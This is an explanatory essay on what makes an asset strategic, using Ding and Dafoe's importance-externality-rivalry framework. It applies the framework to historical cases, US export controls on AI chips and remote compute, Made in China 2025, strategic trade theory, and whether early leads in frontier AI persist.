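# Strategic Assets in International Competition and the Control of AI Technology

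## Why states call some technologies strategic

A strategic asset is a good, resource or technology so important to competition between states that governments do not leave it to markets or to single branches of the armed forces. Oil is the textbook case because twentieth-century navies, air forces and factories all ran on it, and many of the great powers had to import it. Governments began treating computer chips as strategic around 1980. Since the late 2010s, American and Chinese officials have described artificial intelligence (AI) as strategic too.

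A government that calls a technology strategic tends to fund the firms that make it, limit who may buy it, sometimes impose secrecy, and give it the attention of ministers and presidents. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) defines an asset as strategic when a country needs attention from the top of the state to protect its welfare against rivals. An industry with the label can ask for subsidies and protection that other industries cannot, so interest groups and policymakers use the word broadly, as the paper notes.

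Lobbying does not explain every loose use of "strategic", though. In 1986 the US government treated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic. That industry had many firms and was badly organised for lobbying, and Ding and Dafoe find that worries about national defence drove the decision. The category was still too wide, because it included standard machines that many countries could make.

China's industrial plan "Made in China 2025" shows how calling a sector strategic can affect firms at home and abroad. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the plan in 2015. It named ten sectors that Beijing considered strategically important but underdeveloped, including chips and software, aircraft, robots, electric vehicles, medicines and farm machinery. An advisory body then published more than 250 targets for them. The US Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission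 to monitor the security implications of trade with China. The commission's review, *Made in China 2025* (2025), puts state-led investment in chips alone at more than $150 billion by 2024. That is roughly three times what the United States set aside for chip production under the CHIPS and Science Act. Beijing also used tax breaks, barriers to foreign entrants, forced technology transfers and purchases by state-owned firms.

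Made in China 2025 caused trouble for China abroad. In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative published a report of nearly 200 pages on unfair Chinese trade practices, on the same day that the Trump administration announced $60 billion in tariffs on China. Laskai's *Why Does Everyone Hate Made in China 2025?* counts 116 mentions of the plan in that report, compared with thirteen of China's Cybersecurity Law, which had long been a problem for American companies. The plan's aim of self-sufficiency alarmed foreign governments most. Chinese manufacturers were to supply 70 percent of core components and basic materials in industries such as aerospace and telecommunications equipment by 2025, and the economies of countries like Germany and South Korea depend heavily on exporting such goods. The tariffs did not end the policy, which continued under new names, according to The Wire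 China's *Factory of Dreams* (2025). This suggests that Beijing had come to see the slogan as more of a liability than the programme itself.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judges that China broadly met its goals in about half of the plan's sectors. It fell far short in chips, where domestic firms were supposed to hold half of the home market by 2020 but self-sufficiency that year was 16.6 percent. Yet China's share of world capacity for older, less advanced logic chips rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. It is hard to say how much the plan contributed to China's gains, since China was already on course to dominate shipbuilding and electrical equipment before the plan existed.

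Farm machinery and advanced chips were on the same list, and Ding and Dafoe complain that in the US-Chinese rivalry, assets have often been called strategic without an explanation of what makes them so. They quote the political scientist David Baldwin, who wrote in *Economic Statecraft* (1985) that widespread misunderstanding of "strategic goods" was "one of the biggest impediments to intelligent discussions of economic statecraft", the use of trade and money as tools of foreign policy. Baldwin was writing against the background of the Cold War embargoes. *Strategic Trade, Embargoes, and Imperfect Competition* describes an embargo list with three categories: weapons, nuclear goods, and "strategic goods" with both military and civilian uses. There was no detailed public information on what put a good in the third category, though about 80 percent of it seemed to be electronics. A 1951 US law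 produced another list, and countries that exported the goods on it risked losing American aid.

Washington was not much better at identifying strategic technologies when Japan became the competitor it feared. In 1986 the Commerce Department reported a US trade deficit of $2.6 billion in high-tech industries, and new councils, commissions and institutes began to study strategic technologies. Ding and Dafoe recount that when analysts counted high-tech products instead of high-tech industries, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion. The industry figures had included products such as scales and cash registers. In 1990 the government set up a National Critical Technologies Panel to decide which technologies were critical, but the panel offered no criteria and left the decision to its thirteen members.

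### Externalities and spillovers

Economics offers a better starting point than lists of strategic technologies. One useful concept is the externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others, so the person acting does not take it into account. For example, someone who heats a house with a wood stove pays for the wood and enjoys the warmth, but the neighbours get the smoke. The owner therefore burns more wood than is best for the street as a whole.

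A spillover here means a positive externality, a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for it. For example, a bakery might put up with two years of burnt loaves while it trains apprentices, then lose half of them to another bakery across town. The town gets better bread, but the first bakery gets only half of the return on the training, so it trains fewer apprentices than the town would like.

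Firms behave in the same way with technology. A company that pays for basic research cannot collect from everyone who later profits from the results, and so it does too little of it. A company that buys a vital part from the cheapest foreign supplier looks at the price. It has much less reason to look at what happens to the rest of the country if that supplier's government one day stops the shipments. Ding and Dafoe extend the idea to armed services, since a navy has its own mission and budget and will not fully weigh what its equipment could do for the air force. Nobody below the national government has a sufficient reason to act in these cases. (For the asset to count as strategic, the externality must also be important and must favour one state over its rivals.)

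An asset's strategic importance is a reason for states to pay attention to it, but does not by itself justify a subsidy. Ding and Dafoe warn against moving straight from identifying a strategic asset to adopting an industrial policy for it, because cost overruns, wasteful lobbying and bad bets on particular firms can do more damage than the market failure the policy was meant to correct.

### How an AI model is made and used

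Developers build AI models using chips that specialised firms design. Very few factories in the world can make the most advanced ones. Operators link thousands of chips in data centres, large buildings with heavy supplies of power and cooling, so that the chips can work on a single task. To train a model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it. At each step the model predicts a missing piece of the data, and software measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the next prediction slightly better. After weeks or months, the developer stops training and saves these numbers, called the model weights, as a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. The computing power used to train and run models is called compute, and the most capable general models at any given time are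 called frontier models.

The maker of an AI model usually keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, and users send requests over the internet. The maker can then watch the traffic, refuse requests or close accounts. Some makers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users with suitable hardware can run and alter these models without permission, and the maker cannot recall the copies.

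These differences matter a great deal to a government that wants to keep AI from a rival. Chips have to be physically shipped, while a file of weights costs almost nothing to copy. Compute falls between the two, because a company in Shanghai can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model there without any chip entering China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule of 19 November 2026, is an attempt to restrict this kind of remote access.

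### How an export control works

An export control requires a government licence before anyone supplies an item to certain countries, firms or people. In the United States, the most important agency for AI export controls is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Its main powers rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Among other agencies, the State Department controls arms exports and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of reactor parts. BIS deals mostly with goods that have civilian uses but can also be used by an army or a spy agency.

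US export controls start with the Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical features, and sellers check their products against it. A listed item does not always need a licence, and neither does every item subject to US law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states this explicitly in *Part 734*, the section of its rules that sets out their scope. Whether an item needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. BIS therefore also keeps lists of foreign firms that it regards as a threat. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions on listed firms to certain affiliates. It suspended that extension in November 2025 and has now prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

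When a sale needs a licence, the outcome depends on how officials review the application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they have a strong reason to refuse. In case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) used all three in a rule on advanced chips. It presumed approval for most destinations that needed a licence, presumed denial for Macau and a set of countries called Country Group D:5, and reviewed certain items case by case. BIS has since amended the policy, but the terms and the country group remain in use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.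 The presumption often matters more than the list does, because a licence requirement is mostly paperwork and delay under a presumption of approval but close to a ban under a presumption of denial.

US export controls also apply abroad, both to American goods and to many foreign goods with American content. For example, a German firm might sell a machine for $1 million that contains $200,000 worth of controlled American parts. US rules normally wouldn't cover the machine if it went to China, because the American share would have to exceed 25 percent, but they would cover it if it went to Iran, where the threshold is 10 percent. Some items have no threshold. With certain exclusions, some foreign chip-making machines bound for China fall under US rules if they contain even one American chip of a listed kind.

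A foreign product can fall under US law without containing anything American. The "foreign direct product" rules cover certain goods that foreign firms make directly with specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment was made with such technology. A chip made in Taiwan may be covered for this reason alone. Few advanced chip factories operate without American tools, so these rules give the US government a say over a good deal of trade between other countries.

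Knowledge is harder to control. The rules exempt published information and software, the results of fundamental research, ordinary university teaching, and published patents unless the government has placed the invention under a secrecy order. But sharing unpublished know-how can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include releasing technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a typical university guide for researchers, lists oral briefings, demonstrations and site visits among the ways it can happen. Under the Bureau's rules, the release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. So if a Chinese engineer on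 a work visa attends a technical briefing at a Californian chip company, the company may need the same licence it would need to send the slides to Shanghai.

BIS often puts a rule into force before asking for comments, which companies dislike. After the first broad chip controls of October 2022, one commenter objected that only a small group of specialists could understand them. BIS disagreed, though it simplified the text a year later. It defended the speed by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts, which is hard to dispute. Its relationship with industry has since grown more distant. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) describes a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement and consults companies less.

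On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in government usage, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The "SI semiconductors" in the November rule on remote access are AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued that rule, but according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, directed the work and wrote the text.

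## What makes an asset strategic: importance, externality and rivalry

Before Ding and Dafoe proposed their definition, scholars mostly explained strategic assets by their military usefulness, by the lack of substitutes for them, or by the unusual returns they could bring a country. Each account is partly right, but a government cannot use any of them to determine which assets need its attention.

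### The older accounts

Ding and Dafoe associate the military account with the economist Thomas Schelling, writing in 1958. On this view, a good is strategic if armed forces can use it. This definition excludes very little, because armed forces use almost everything. Ripsman (2000), in *The Political Economy of Security*, lists food, the metals and minerals that go into weapons, oil and other fuels, and "a host of other materials" that keep farms, factories and armies going in wartime. In a note he adds labour, machinery and infrastructure. In both world wars, governments kept adding to their lists of forbidden exports until the lists covered almost all goods, because very few commodities are irrelevant to a war effort.

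An asset can also be militarily useful without needing attention from higher levels of government. Soldiers need boots to march, for example, but the army knows this and buys them.

A different group of writers asks how hard a good is to replace. Ding and Dafoe cite Osgood for this view, along with a four-part test by Ripsman and Jean-Marc Blanchard. This is an improvement, because a country can import a great deal of something and be in little danger as long as it could buy from someone else or use a substitute. Ripsman criticises studies that measure dependence by the volume of trade or its share of national income. Such figures may show how exposed a country is, but not how much a cut-off would harm it, because they leave out alternative suppliers and the importance of the goods. He relies on a distinction by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. A state is only "sensitive"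 to a disruption if it has policies available that would limit the long-term costs, and "vulnerable" if it would suffer significant long-term costs whatever policies it adopted.

The First World War shows how misleading import figures can be. British farmers had cut back on major crops for decades before 1914, and the country relied on food from overseas, while Germany still grew most of its own. Each side tried to blockade the other, but only Germany ran short of food. *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* attributes Britain's success to a flexible economy with a large capacity for substitution. It also finds that the blockade caused at most about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption. Most of the fall came from a collapse in German production, after the government mobilised too much of the economy for the war.

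A lack of substitutes matters only when somebody might cut off the supply. A country may also want an asset because an early lead would keep competitors out of the market for decades, or because the asset makes many other industries more productive. Someone who looks only for missing substitutes will overlook these benefits. A good can also be irreplaceable without needing government attention. For example, a drug company that would go bankrupt without a certain ingredient already has a strong reason to stockpile it.

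The third account comes from economics. In his 1986 work on strategic trade policy, Paul Krugman asked whether some industries give a country unusual returns, either as high profits or as benefits to the rest of the economy. As an example of high profits, suppose the world market for a very large airliner has room for only one maker. A firm that has the market to itself earns $10 billion, but if two firms enter, each loses $1 billion. Now one government promises its own firm $2 billion for entering. That firm will gain at least $1 billion whatever its foreign competitor does, so it enters. The competitor sees this and stays out. The subsidy only moves money around within the country, and the country gains $10 billion in profits that might have gone abroad.

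Ding and Dafoe borrow a good deal from strategic trade theory, which explains why a free market can leave a country with less than it could have had. The theory's weakness is that it focuses on economic returns and barely covers war or embargoes. A part with sales of a few million dollars a year yields profits too small for countries to compete over, yet a missile programme may halt without it. The theory also gives a government no particular reason to care whether a foreign competitor is in a friendly or a hostile country.

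### The formula

Ding and Dafoe combine these ideas in a formula:

strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's military or economic value. The Bush School's *Defining Economic Statecraft* similarly separates an economic channel from a military one, through which economic exchange directly strengthens a country's ability to fight. Externality is the extent to which firms and individual military services leave the asset's effects out of their decisions.

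The last factor, nationalization, is the degree to which the externality is rivalrous, meaning that the gain or loss falls on one state and not equally on its rivals. The name is unfortunate, because the factor has nothing to do with the state taking over companies.

The factors are multiplied rather than added because a government has no special reason to step in if any one of them is missing. If the asset is unimportant, there is little to gain. If there is no externality, firms and armed services already have reason to do what is best for the country. If the benefit reaches every country equally, the government may still want to act, but it has reason to cooperate with other states rather than compete with them over the asset.

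Multiplying the three factors can rank assets differently from adding them. In an invented example with each factor scored from 0 to 1, one asset is very important (0.9) and highly rivalrous (0.9), but its externality is low (0.1) because firms already take almost all of its effects into account. Its strategic level is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. A second asset that scores 0.6 on every factor reaches 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, more than two and a half times as much. Adding the scores would rank the first asset higher, at 1.9 to 1.8.

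The example also suggests that an analyst should look first at externality. If the first asset's externality is 0.2 instead of 0.1, its strategic level doubles, whereas if its importance is 1.0 instead of 0.9, the level rises only from 0.081 to 0.09. Public arguments about strategic technologies are very often about importance. When everyone already agrees that an asset is important, arguing about how important it is is nearly a waste of time, and it would be more useful to ask what firms are failing to do about the asset.

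Ding and Dafoe describe three forms of important rivalrous externality, each of which makes an asset strategic. The cumulative logic applies when early leads, scale or experience keep later entrants out. The infrastructure logic applies when an asset raises the productivity of many other sectors or military systems. The dependency logic applies when an asset is essential, hard to replace and available from only a few suppliers, who could cut it off. An asset can fit more than one of these logics.

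### Applying the formula to familiar cases

The formula and the military account differ on machine guns. These weapons have been vital in war, and any advantage they bring comes at the enemy's expense. But they score low on the formula because their externality is small. Nearly all of their effects fall within the mission of the army that buys them, and its own staff can decide how many it needs.

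Wheat scores low too, although people need food more than machine guns. Many countries grow it and other foods can replace it, so a miller who buys from the cheapest supplier doesn't put the country in much danger. Britain's experience in the First World War supports this. Ripsman writes, however, that German submarines nearly knocked Britain out of the Second World War by attacking supply convoys. An island can replace one country's wheat with another's, but all imported wheat has to arrive by sea. Britain's strategic asset here, if it had one, was probably the merchant fleet and its escorts, which a government focused on wheat statistics could easily have missed.

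The ozone layer is different because the externality is enormous. The layer protects people from ultraviolet radiation, and the firms that made ozone-destroying chemicals had little reason to consider the damage they caused. But both the damage and the benefit of stopping it reached every country, so no state could gain much on its rivals by saving the ozone layer. By this definition, it is important but not a strategic asset.

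Ding and Dafoe's cases also include ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France. Fusion could be extremely valuable, and private firms may well invest too little in research that will take decades to pay off. But China, Russia, the United States and the European Union are all members of ITER, so the benefits do not favour one of them. A secret national fusion programme with the same physics could score much higher. Basic science comes out low for a related reason, because scientists publish their results and a rival can read them. (Some of the benefit does stay at home, with the people who did the work and the students they trained, so basic science doesn't score zero.)

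Aircraft engines rank high on all three factors. Air forces and airlines both depend on them, very few firms can build good ones, and the knowledge is hard for a rival to copy. The firm that develops an engine considers its own sales but has no reason to weigh the technology's full effect on the country's position in the world.

Nuclear weapons can, surprisingly, score close to zero, even though hardly anything is more important to a state or more rivalrous. This is because their externality can be close to zero. The head of government usually controls them directly, and the state already weighs all of their effects on the country, so nobody lower down is deciding about them with the wrong incentives.

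This sounds absurd because the theory is ambiguous about which externality to measure. It could be the externality that remains after the state has stepped in, or the one that would exist if the state left the matter to firms and individual services. For nuclear weapons, the first is small and the second is huge. The first measure helps a government decide where to direct extra attention, while the second is closer to what people normally mean by "strategic". A low score on the first measure doesn't justify ignoring nuclear weapons, because the externality would soon return if the government did so.

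### The American rivalry with Japan

Governments can overlook a strategic asset or treat an asset as strategic when it is not. The theory is about which assets deserve the state's attention. It does not predict which ones will get it, since that also depends on lobbying, fear, habit and bad statistics.

Ding and Dafoe use this distinction to study how the United States responded to Japanese competition in the late 1980s. They look for false positives, which are assets that the government treated as strategic although they score low under the theory, and false negatives, which are high-scoring assets that the government neglected. Their examples include steel and supercomputers for the cumulative logic, Pentagon software for the infrastructure logic, and machine tools and rayon fibre for the dependency logic. The government worried about the whole machine-tool industry but paid too little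 attention to rayon fibre, which its rockets needed.

The "high-tech" trade deficit was a false alarm caused by using too broad a category. Even the corrected figure, a surplus, was a poor guide to policy, because a trade balance adds up prices, and the price of a part may be tiny compared with the damage its absence would do. A country can sell $50 billion more in high-tech products than it buys and still depend on a single foreign factory for a part worth $1 million.

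The study concludes that the theory would have helped the US government avoid mistakes in both directions. Ding and Dafoe present the case as an illustration of their theory rather than a causal proof. Their caution is justified, because they use the theory itself to decide which assets deserved attention, so a disagreement between the theory and American officials cannot show by itself that the officials were wrong. A harder test would have people score many assets using only what officials knew in 1985, and then check whether neglecting the high scorers did more harm than neglecting the others.

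### Objections to the theory

The most practical objection is that there is no agreed way to measure the three factors. In the invented example above, the very important asset scored far below the mediocre one because its externality was only 0.1. If another analyst put the externality at 0.27, the ranking would reverse. Two reasonable analysts could easily differ by that much, and no instrument exists to settle the disagreement.

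Governments also struggle with simpler questions, such as which dependencies are most dangerous. *Critical Conditions*, from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, criticizes the United States and its allies for having no shared method for ranking them, and warns that "if everything is critical, nothing is". Kowalski, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines trade dependencies broadly, as commercial links whose unexpected disruption could do great economic or social harm and which another state could use for coercion. He treats measuring them as a separate challenge.

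Recent work shows that measurement is at least possible for imports. Leshner (2026) screened about 5,000 categories of traded goods from 2007 to 2024 to find those that China depends on others for. A good passed the first filter only if China's imports of it were at least four times its exports for five years in a row, which helps to exclude temporary shortages and other accidents. Leshner kept only the goods that met every criterion, which resembles multiplication because a high score on one test can't make up for failing another.

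The Strategic Dependency Index in *Quantifying EU Strategic Dependence* uses a demand model to estimate how easily European buyers could switch to another country or a similar product, allowing for persistent tastes. *Quantifying strategic dependance* (2026) then calculates the effect of a 10 percent rise in the price of everything the EU imports from outside. Petroleum oils, liquefied natural gas, iron ores and certain basic metals cause the largest losses. The index ranks basic metals as highly strategic even though their imports are only moderately concentrated, so an official relying on the usual concentration figures could have missed them.

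These studies answer part of the objection, but they are mainly about dependency and don't isolate the externality. When oil becomes more expensive, much of the loss falls on the firms and households that buy it, and they already have a reason to prepare for it. A large loss is therefore good evidence that oil is important, but weaker evidence that the market is failing to protect the country. Analysts still have to judge the externality for themselves, even though it is the most central factor in Ding and Dafoe's theory.

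Another objection is that no asset is strategic in itself, only in relation to what a state is trying to do. Some analysts even define a strategic good as one that a country produces inefficiently at home and needs for a given strategy. In the First World War, for example, British planners at first expected a short war on the Continent, in which Germany would not have time to turn most imports into fighting power. They therefore let practically all indirect trade with Germany continue and restricted the export of only a fifth of the goods that Britain eventually kept from the enemy. Britain restricted more goods as it came to expect a longer war, although the goods themselves had not changed.

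Ding and Dafoe can accept all this. An asset's importance depends on the state and its situation, so sugar may score differently in a six-week war than in a four-year one. But this means that two officials who disagree about the next war will also disagree about what is strategic, and they can't use the formula to decide which forecast to believe. At best, they can use it to see that their disagreement is about the forecast.

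Whether an asset looks strategic also depends on how broadly it is defined. "Electronics" may look strategic because of a few components, and a single component may look trivial to someone who doesn't know what depends on it. Even some of Leshner's 5,000 categories are broad. One six-digit customs code covers processors and controllers, from the simple chip in a washing machine to far more powerful ones.

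Under the dependency logic, it usually makes sense to analyze an asset at the level of the part or material that few suppliers can provide. But analyzing too narrowly can be a mistake under the infrastructure logic. The benefits of electricity came from generators, wires, motors and redesigned factories working together, and an official who assessed each component separately might have found none of them strategic. The theory has no general rule for choosing the level, which leaves some room for the lobbying the theory should help officials resist. An industry can ask for protection for its whole sector because one of its products is irreplaceable.

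A further worry is that hindsight makes it easy to see which American industries of the 1980s deserved attention. How much this matters depends on the logic. Officials at the time could have learned how many firms made a certain fibre for rockets by asking the contractors, but they could not have known whether a lead in supercomputers would last for twenty years. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying present dependencies than for picking the technologies that will dominate later, although governments want help with the second task at least as much.

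Finally, Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the risk of government failure. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* warns that leaders without a clear strategy may treat too many technologies as security matters, distort markets and invest where they have no prospect of meaningful influence. Self-sufficiency can weaken a country's defences as well as its economy. Ripsman points to the lower-quality synthetic oil that Germany had to make during the Second World War, and to what it would cost a country like Canada to build its own fighter aircraft instead of buying American F-18s.

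But attention from the state might lead to a stockpile, a second supplier in a friendly country, or a decision to do nothing, rather than to a subsidy or a national industry. Ding and Dafoe write in the 2021 version of their article that the framework "cannot resolve debates about strategic assets" and offer it as a vocabulary for making those debates more productive.

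## Early leads and barriers to entry

Under the cumulative logic, a firm or country's early lead makes it harder for others to enter. Ding and Dafoe use aircraft engines as their standard case. Despite government support, China's defence firms still lagged behind the top producers when the article came out in 2021.

### How a lead becomes a barrier

Fixed costs are one source of the barrier to entry. If a new aircraft costs $10 billion to develop, a firm that sells 1,000 of them has to recover $10 million on each, while a newcomer that sells 100 has to recover $100 million on each. Airlines will not pay an extra $90 million for an equally good aircraft.

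Experience is another barrier to entry, because people get better at making a complicated product by making it, which economists call learning by doing. If each doubling of total output cuts unit cost by 20 percent, a firm that has built 800 aircraft is three doublings ahead of one that has built 100, and its unit cost is about half as high (0.8³ = 0.51). The newcomer has to sell at a loss for years to gain the same experience.

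Network effects can be stronger still. A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it. For example, the most widely used operating system attracts the most programmers, whose programs then attract more users. Ding and Dafoe cite the political scientist Jonathan Caverley's argument that large American arms contractors benefit in a similar way, because each customer or supplier that joins a weapons programme makes it more valuable to the others.

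In most markets, competition passes the gains on to customers. But when barriers to entry are high, the leading firm can keep prices well above its costs, and its home country gets the profits.

Firms may invest too little in gaining such a lead, even if the later profits would more than cover the early losses. Ding and Dafoe point to long waits and risky bets, which many investors avoid. A firm also considers only its own profits, not the value to its country of avoiding the need to buy fighter engines from a rival. An asset must also be important to count as strategic. A new brewing technology might involve a lot of learning by doing, but the beer industry is too small to affect the balance of power.

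### Boeing, Airbus and a subsidy of 10

A government can also make promises that a firm can't. Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, illustrated this with an example based on work by the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer. Boeing and Airbus can each build a 150-seat aircraft, but the market has room for only one of them. All the buyers are in other countries, so a firm's profit is also its country's gain. The profits, in arbitrary units, are as follows:

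| Who produces | Boeing's profit | Airbus's profit | Airbus's profit with a subsidy of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Only Boeing | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Airbus | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a subsidy, the firm that moves first wins. In Krugman's example, Boeing has a head start and commits itself to producing, and Airbus stays out because it would lose 5 by entering the market.

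Suppose that, before Boeing has committed itself, Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 10 for producing. Airbus then gains by producing whether or not Boeing does, so Boeing stays out, as in the earlier airliner example. Europe has spent 10 and Airbus has earned 110, for a net gain of 100 that would otherwise have gone to America.

This depends on Washington doing nothing. If it also promises its firm 10, both firms produce and each earns 5, but each government has paid 10, so each side loses 5 overall. Krugman thinks some industries, such as telecommunications equipment in Europe, resemble a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country is better off intervening than being the only one that doesn't, though all would be better off if nobody did.

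In his aircraft example, by contrast, once Europe has committed itself, America loses 5 by retaliating and nothing by giving up the market, so a government that cared only about national income would give up. But giving up leaves Europe 100 ahead, while retaliating leaves the two sides level. A government that sees Europe as a rival might gladly pay 5 to prevent that lead. The subsidy is therefore much riskier against a rival than against a friend, even though rivalry is the usual reason for wanting one.

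A subsidy can also fail because the government's estimates are wrong. In *Controversies in Trade Policy*, a set of teaching slides, Bishop (2009) supposes that Europe offers Airbus a subsidy of 25 without knowing that Boeing has a better production method. If both firms produce, Boeing earns 5 and Airbus loses 20 before the subsidy. Boeing therefore produces anyway, and the subsidy leaves Airbus with a profit of 5. After the cost of the subsidy, Europe loses 20 instead of gaining the 100 it expected. Even if officials had been right about Airbus, underestimating Boeing's profit by 10 would have been enough to turn Europe's expected gain into a loss.

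Krugman adds that if the market has room for four or five firms, new entrants will compete away nearly all the excess profit, and the subsidy will mostly benefit foreign customers through lower prices. A subsidised industry also bids up the price of labour and materials for other firms at home. A subsidy may also be the wrong tool. In a model by Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman, the best policy was an export subsidy if firms competed by choosing how much to produce, but an export tax if they competed on price.

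Krugman concludes that free trade is still a reasonable rule of thumb, though theory no longer always recommends it. His argument is about income, and a government may decide for security reasons that a domestic maker of fighter engines is worth having even at a loss. It should then defend the subsidy as a security expense and not promise that it will pay for itself.

### Fighters, supercomputers and steel

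Some barriers are high even for a state willing to lose money. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the security scholars Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli note that a 0.1 percent probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter like the F-35. An imitator therefore gains very little by building an engine 99 percent as reliable as the original.

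Many scholars have assumed that rising states enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" (Gilli and Gilli 2019, abstract) because they can copy what others paid to develop. Imperial Germany did this when it built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* argues that imitation has since become much harder because weapons have become much more complex. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli give the example of software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines, which they consider a relatively small error rate. A modern fighter's software runs to millions of lines, so at that rate it would contain thousands of defects, and a single small problem can ruin a mission.

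Ding and Dafoe take from this work the idea that organisations hold much of the knowledge needed to build a stealth fighter. No single engineer knows which of ten thousand small faults have appeared before, who noticed them and what fixed them, so a rival can't get this knowledge by buying a licence, stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers.

A reply in The Diplomat (2019) objects that governments restrict exports of military technology because the technical barriers alone are not high enough. It adds that great powers buy advanced weapons from one another, which Gilli and Gilli do not discuss at length. The first objection is fair, since governments would have little reason to guard blueprints that nobody else could use. But a rival may be able to copy a radar or an engine part long before it can build the whole aircraft, so export controls can be useful even if Gilli and Gilli are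 right that the aircraft itself is hard to copy.

A small industry can be more strategic than a large one. In its rivalry with Japan, the United States protected supercomputers more actively than steel, although the steel market was far larger. Engineers applied what they learned from building one generation of supercomputers to the next, and machines that sold early accumulated software that competitors did not have. By 1993, American firms held 85 percent of Europe's public-sector supercomputer market. They failed to break into Japan, whose government had concluded that its own industry could not compete without substantial protection.

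Steelmaking technology, by contrast, had become standardised and spread easily to other countries. Ding and Dafoe think this is partly why Washington was more willing to make concessions over steel. Early leads generally matter less as a technology matures and its design settles, so an industry can stop being strategic while remaining just as important. Chips have been an exception, because for decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years and no design stayed settled for long.

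### Van Evera's "cumulative resources"

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera uses "cumulative" differently, to describe a resource that helps its owner protect or acquire other resources. How cumulative a resource is depends on how useful it is for this purpose and how much it costs to extract from the territory where it is found.

Van Evera holds that uranium ore became more cumulative once nuclear weapons existed, because a state with such weapons can protect everything else it has. Ding and Dafoe agree that uranium became more important, but say it does not fit their cumulative logic. One country's investment in uranium did not stop others from acquiring it, unless that country tried to corner the world market. Some countries may have worried for a time about being cut off, which would fall under the dependency logic, but uranium turned out to be plentiful and widespread.

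Van Evera's concept is mainly about the formula's importance term, while Ding and Dafoe's is about its externality term. His definition is also hard to limit because states can trade most resources for others, so almost anything valuable helps protect something else.

### Does a lead in frontier AI last?

AI is cumulative in Van Evera's sense if it helps a state gain other kinds of power, and few people doubt that it does. Whether an early lead in AI keeps others from entering the field is much less certain.

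A developer pays to train a model once and can then sell its use to millions of people, so training is a fixed cost, like designing an aircraft. Rising training costs exclude most firms and countries. Scale may also help leaders find better methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods that barely help small models but help large ones a great deal. In its hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run that uses 100,000 times as much compute. A developer with little compute might try the method, see almost no benefit and drop it.

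User data could widen the lead. Ding and Dafoe describe a feedback loop at companies like Facebook and Amazon, in which users supply data, the data improve the models, and better models attract more users. The same may happen with chatbots, but only if their users' data are better than what a competitor can buy or generate.

The highest barrier would come from AI that speeds up AI research. The lab with the best model could use it to build a better one and pull further ahead. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, report fast progress in the skills a model would need for this.

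There is less agreement about whether AI is already speeding up the labs. METR's analysis of data from OpenAI points towards faster progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, compared the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of the company's code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and its loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second.

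AI doing research is only one possible explanation. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the results of two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Any recovery looks dramatic after such a long plateau. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small.

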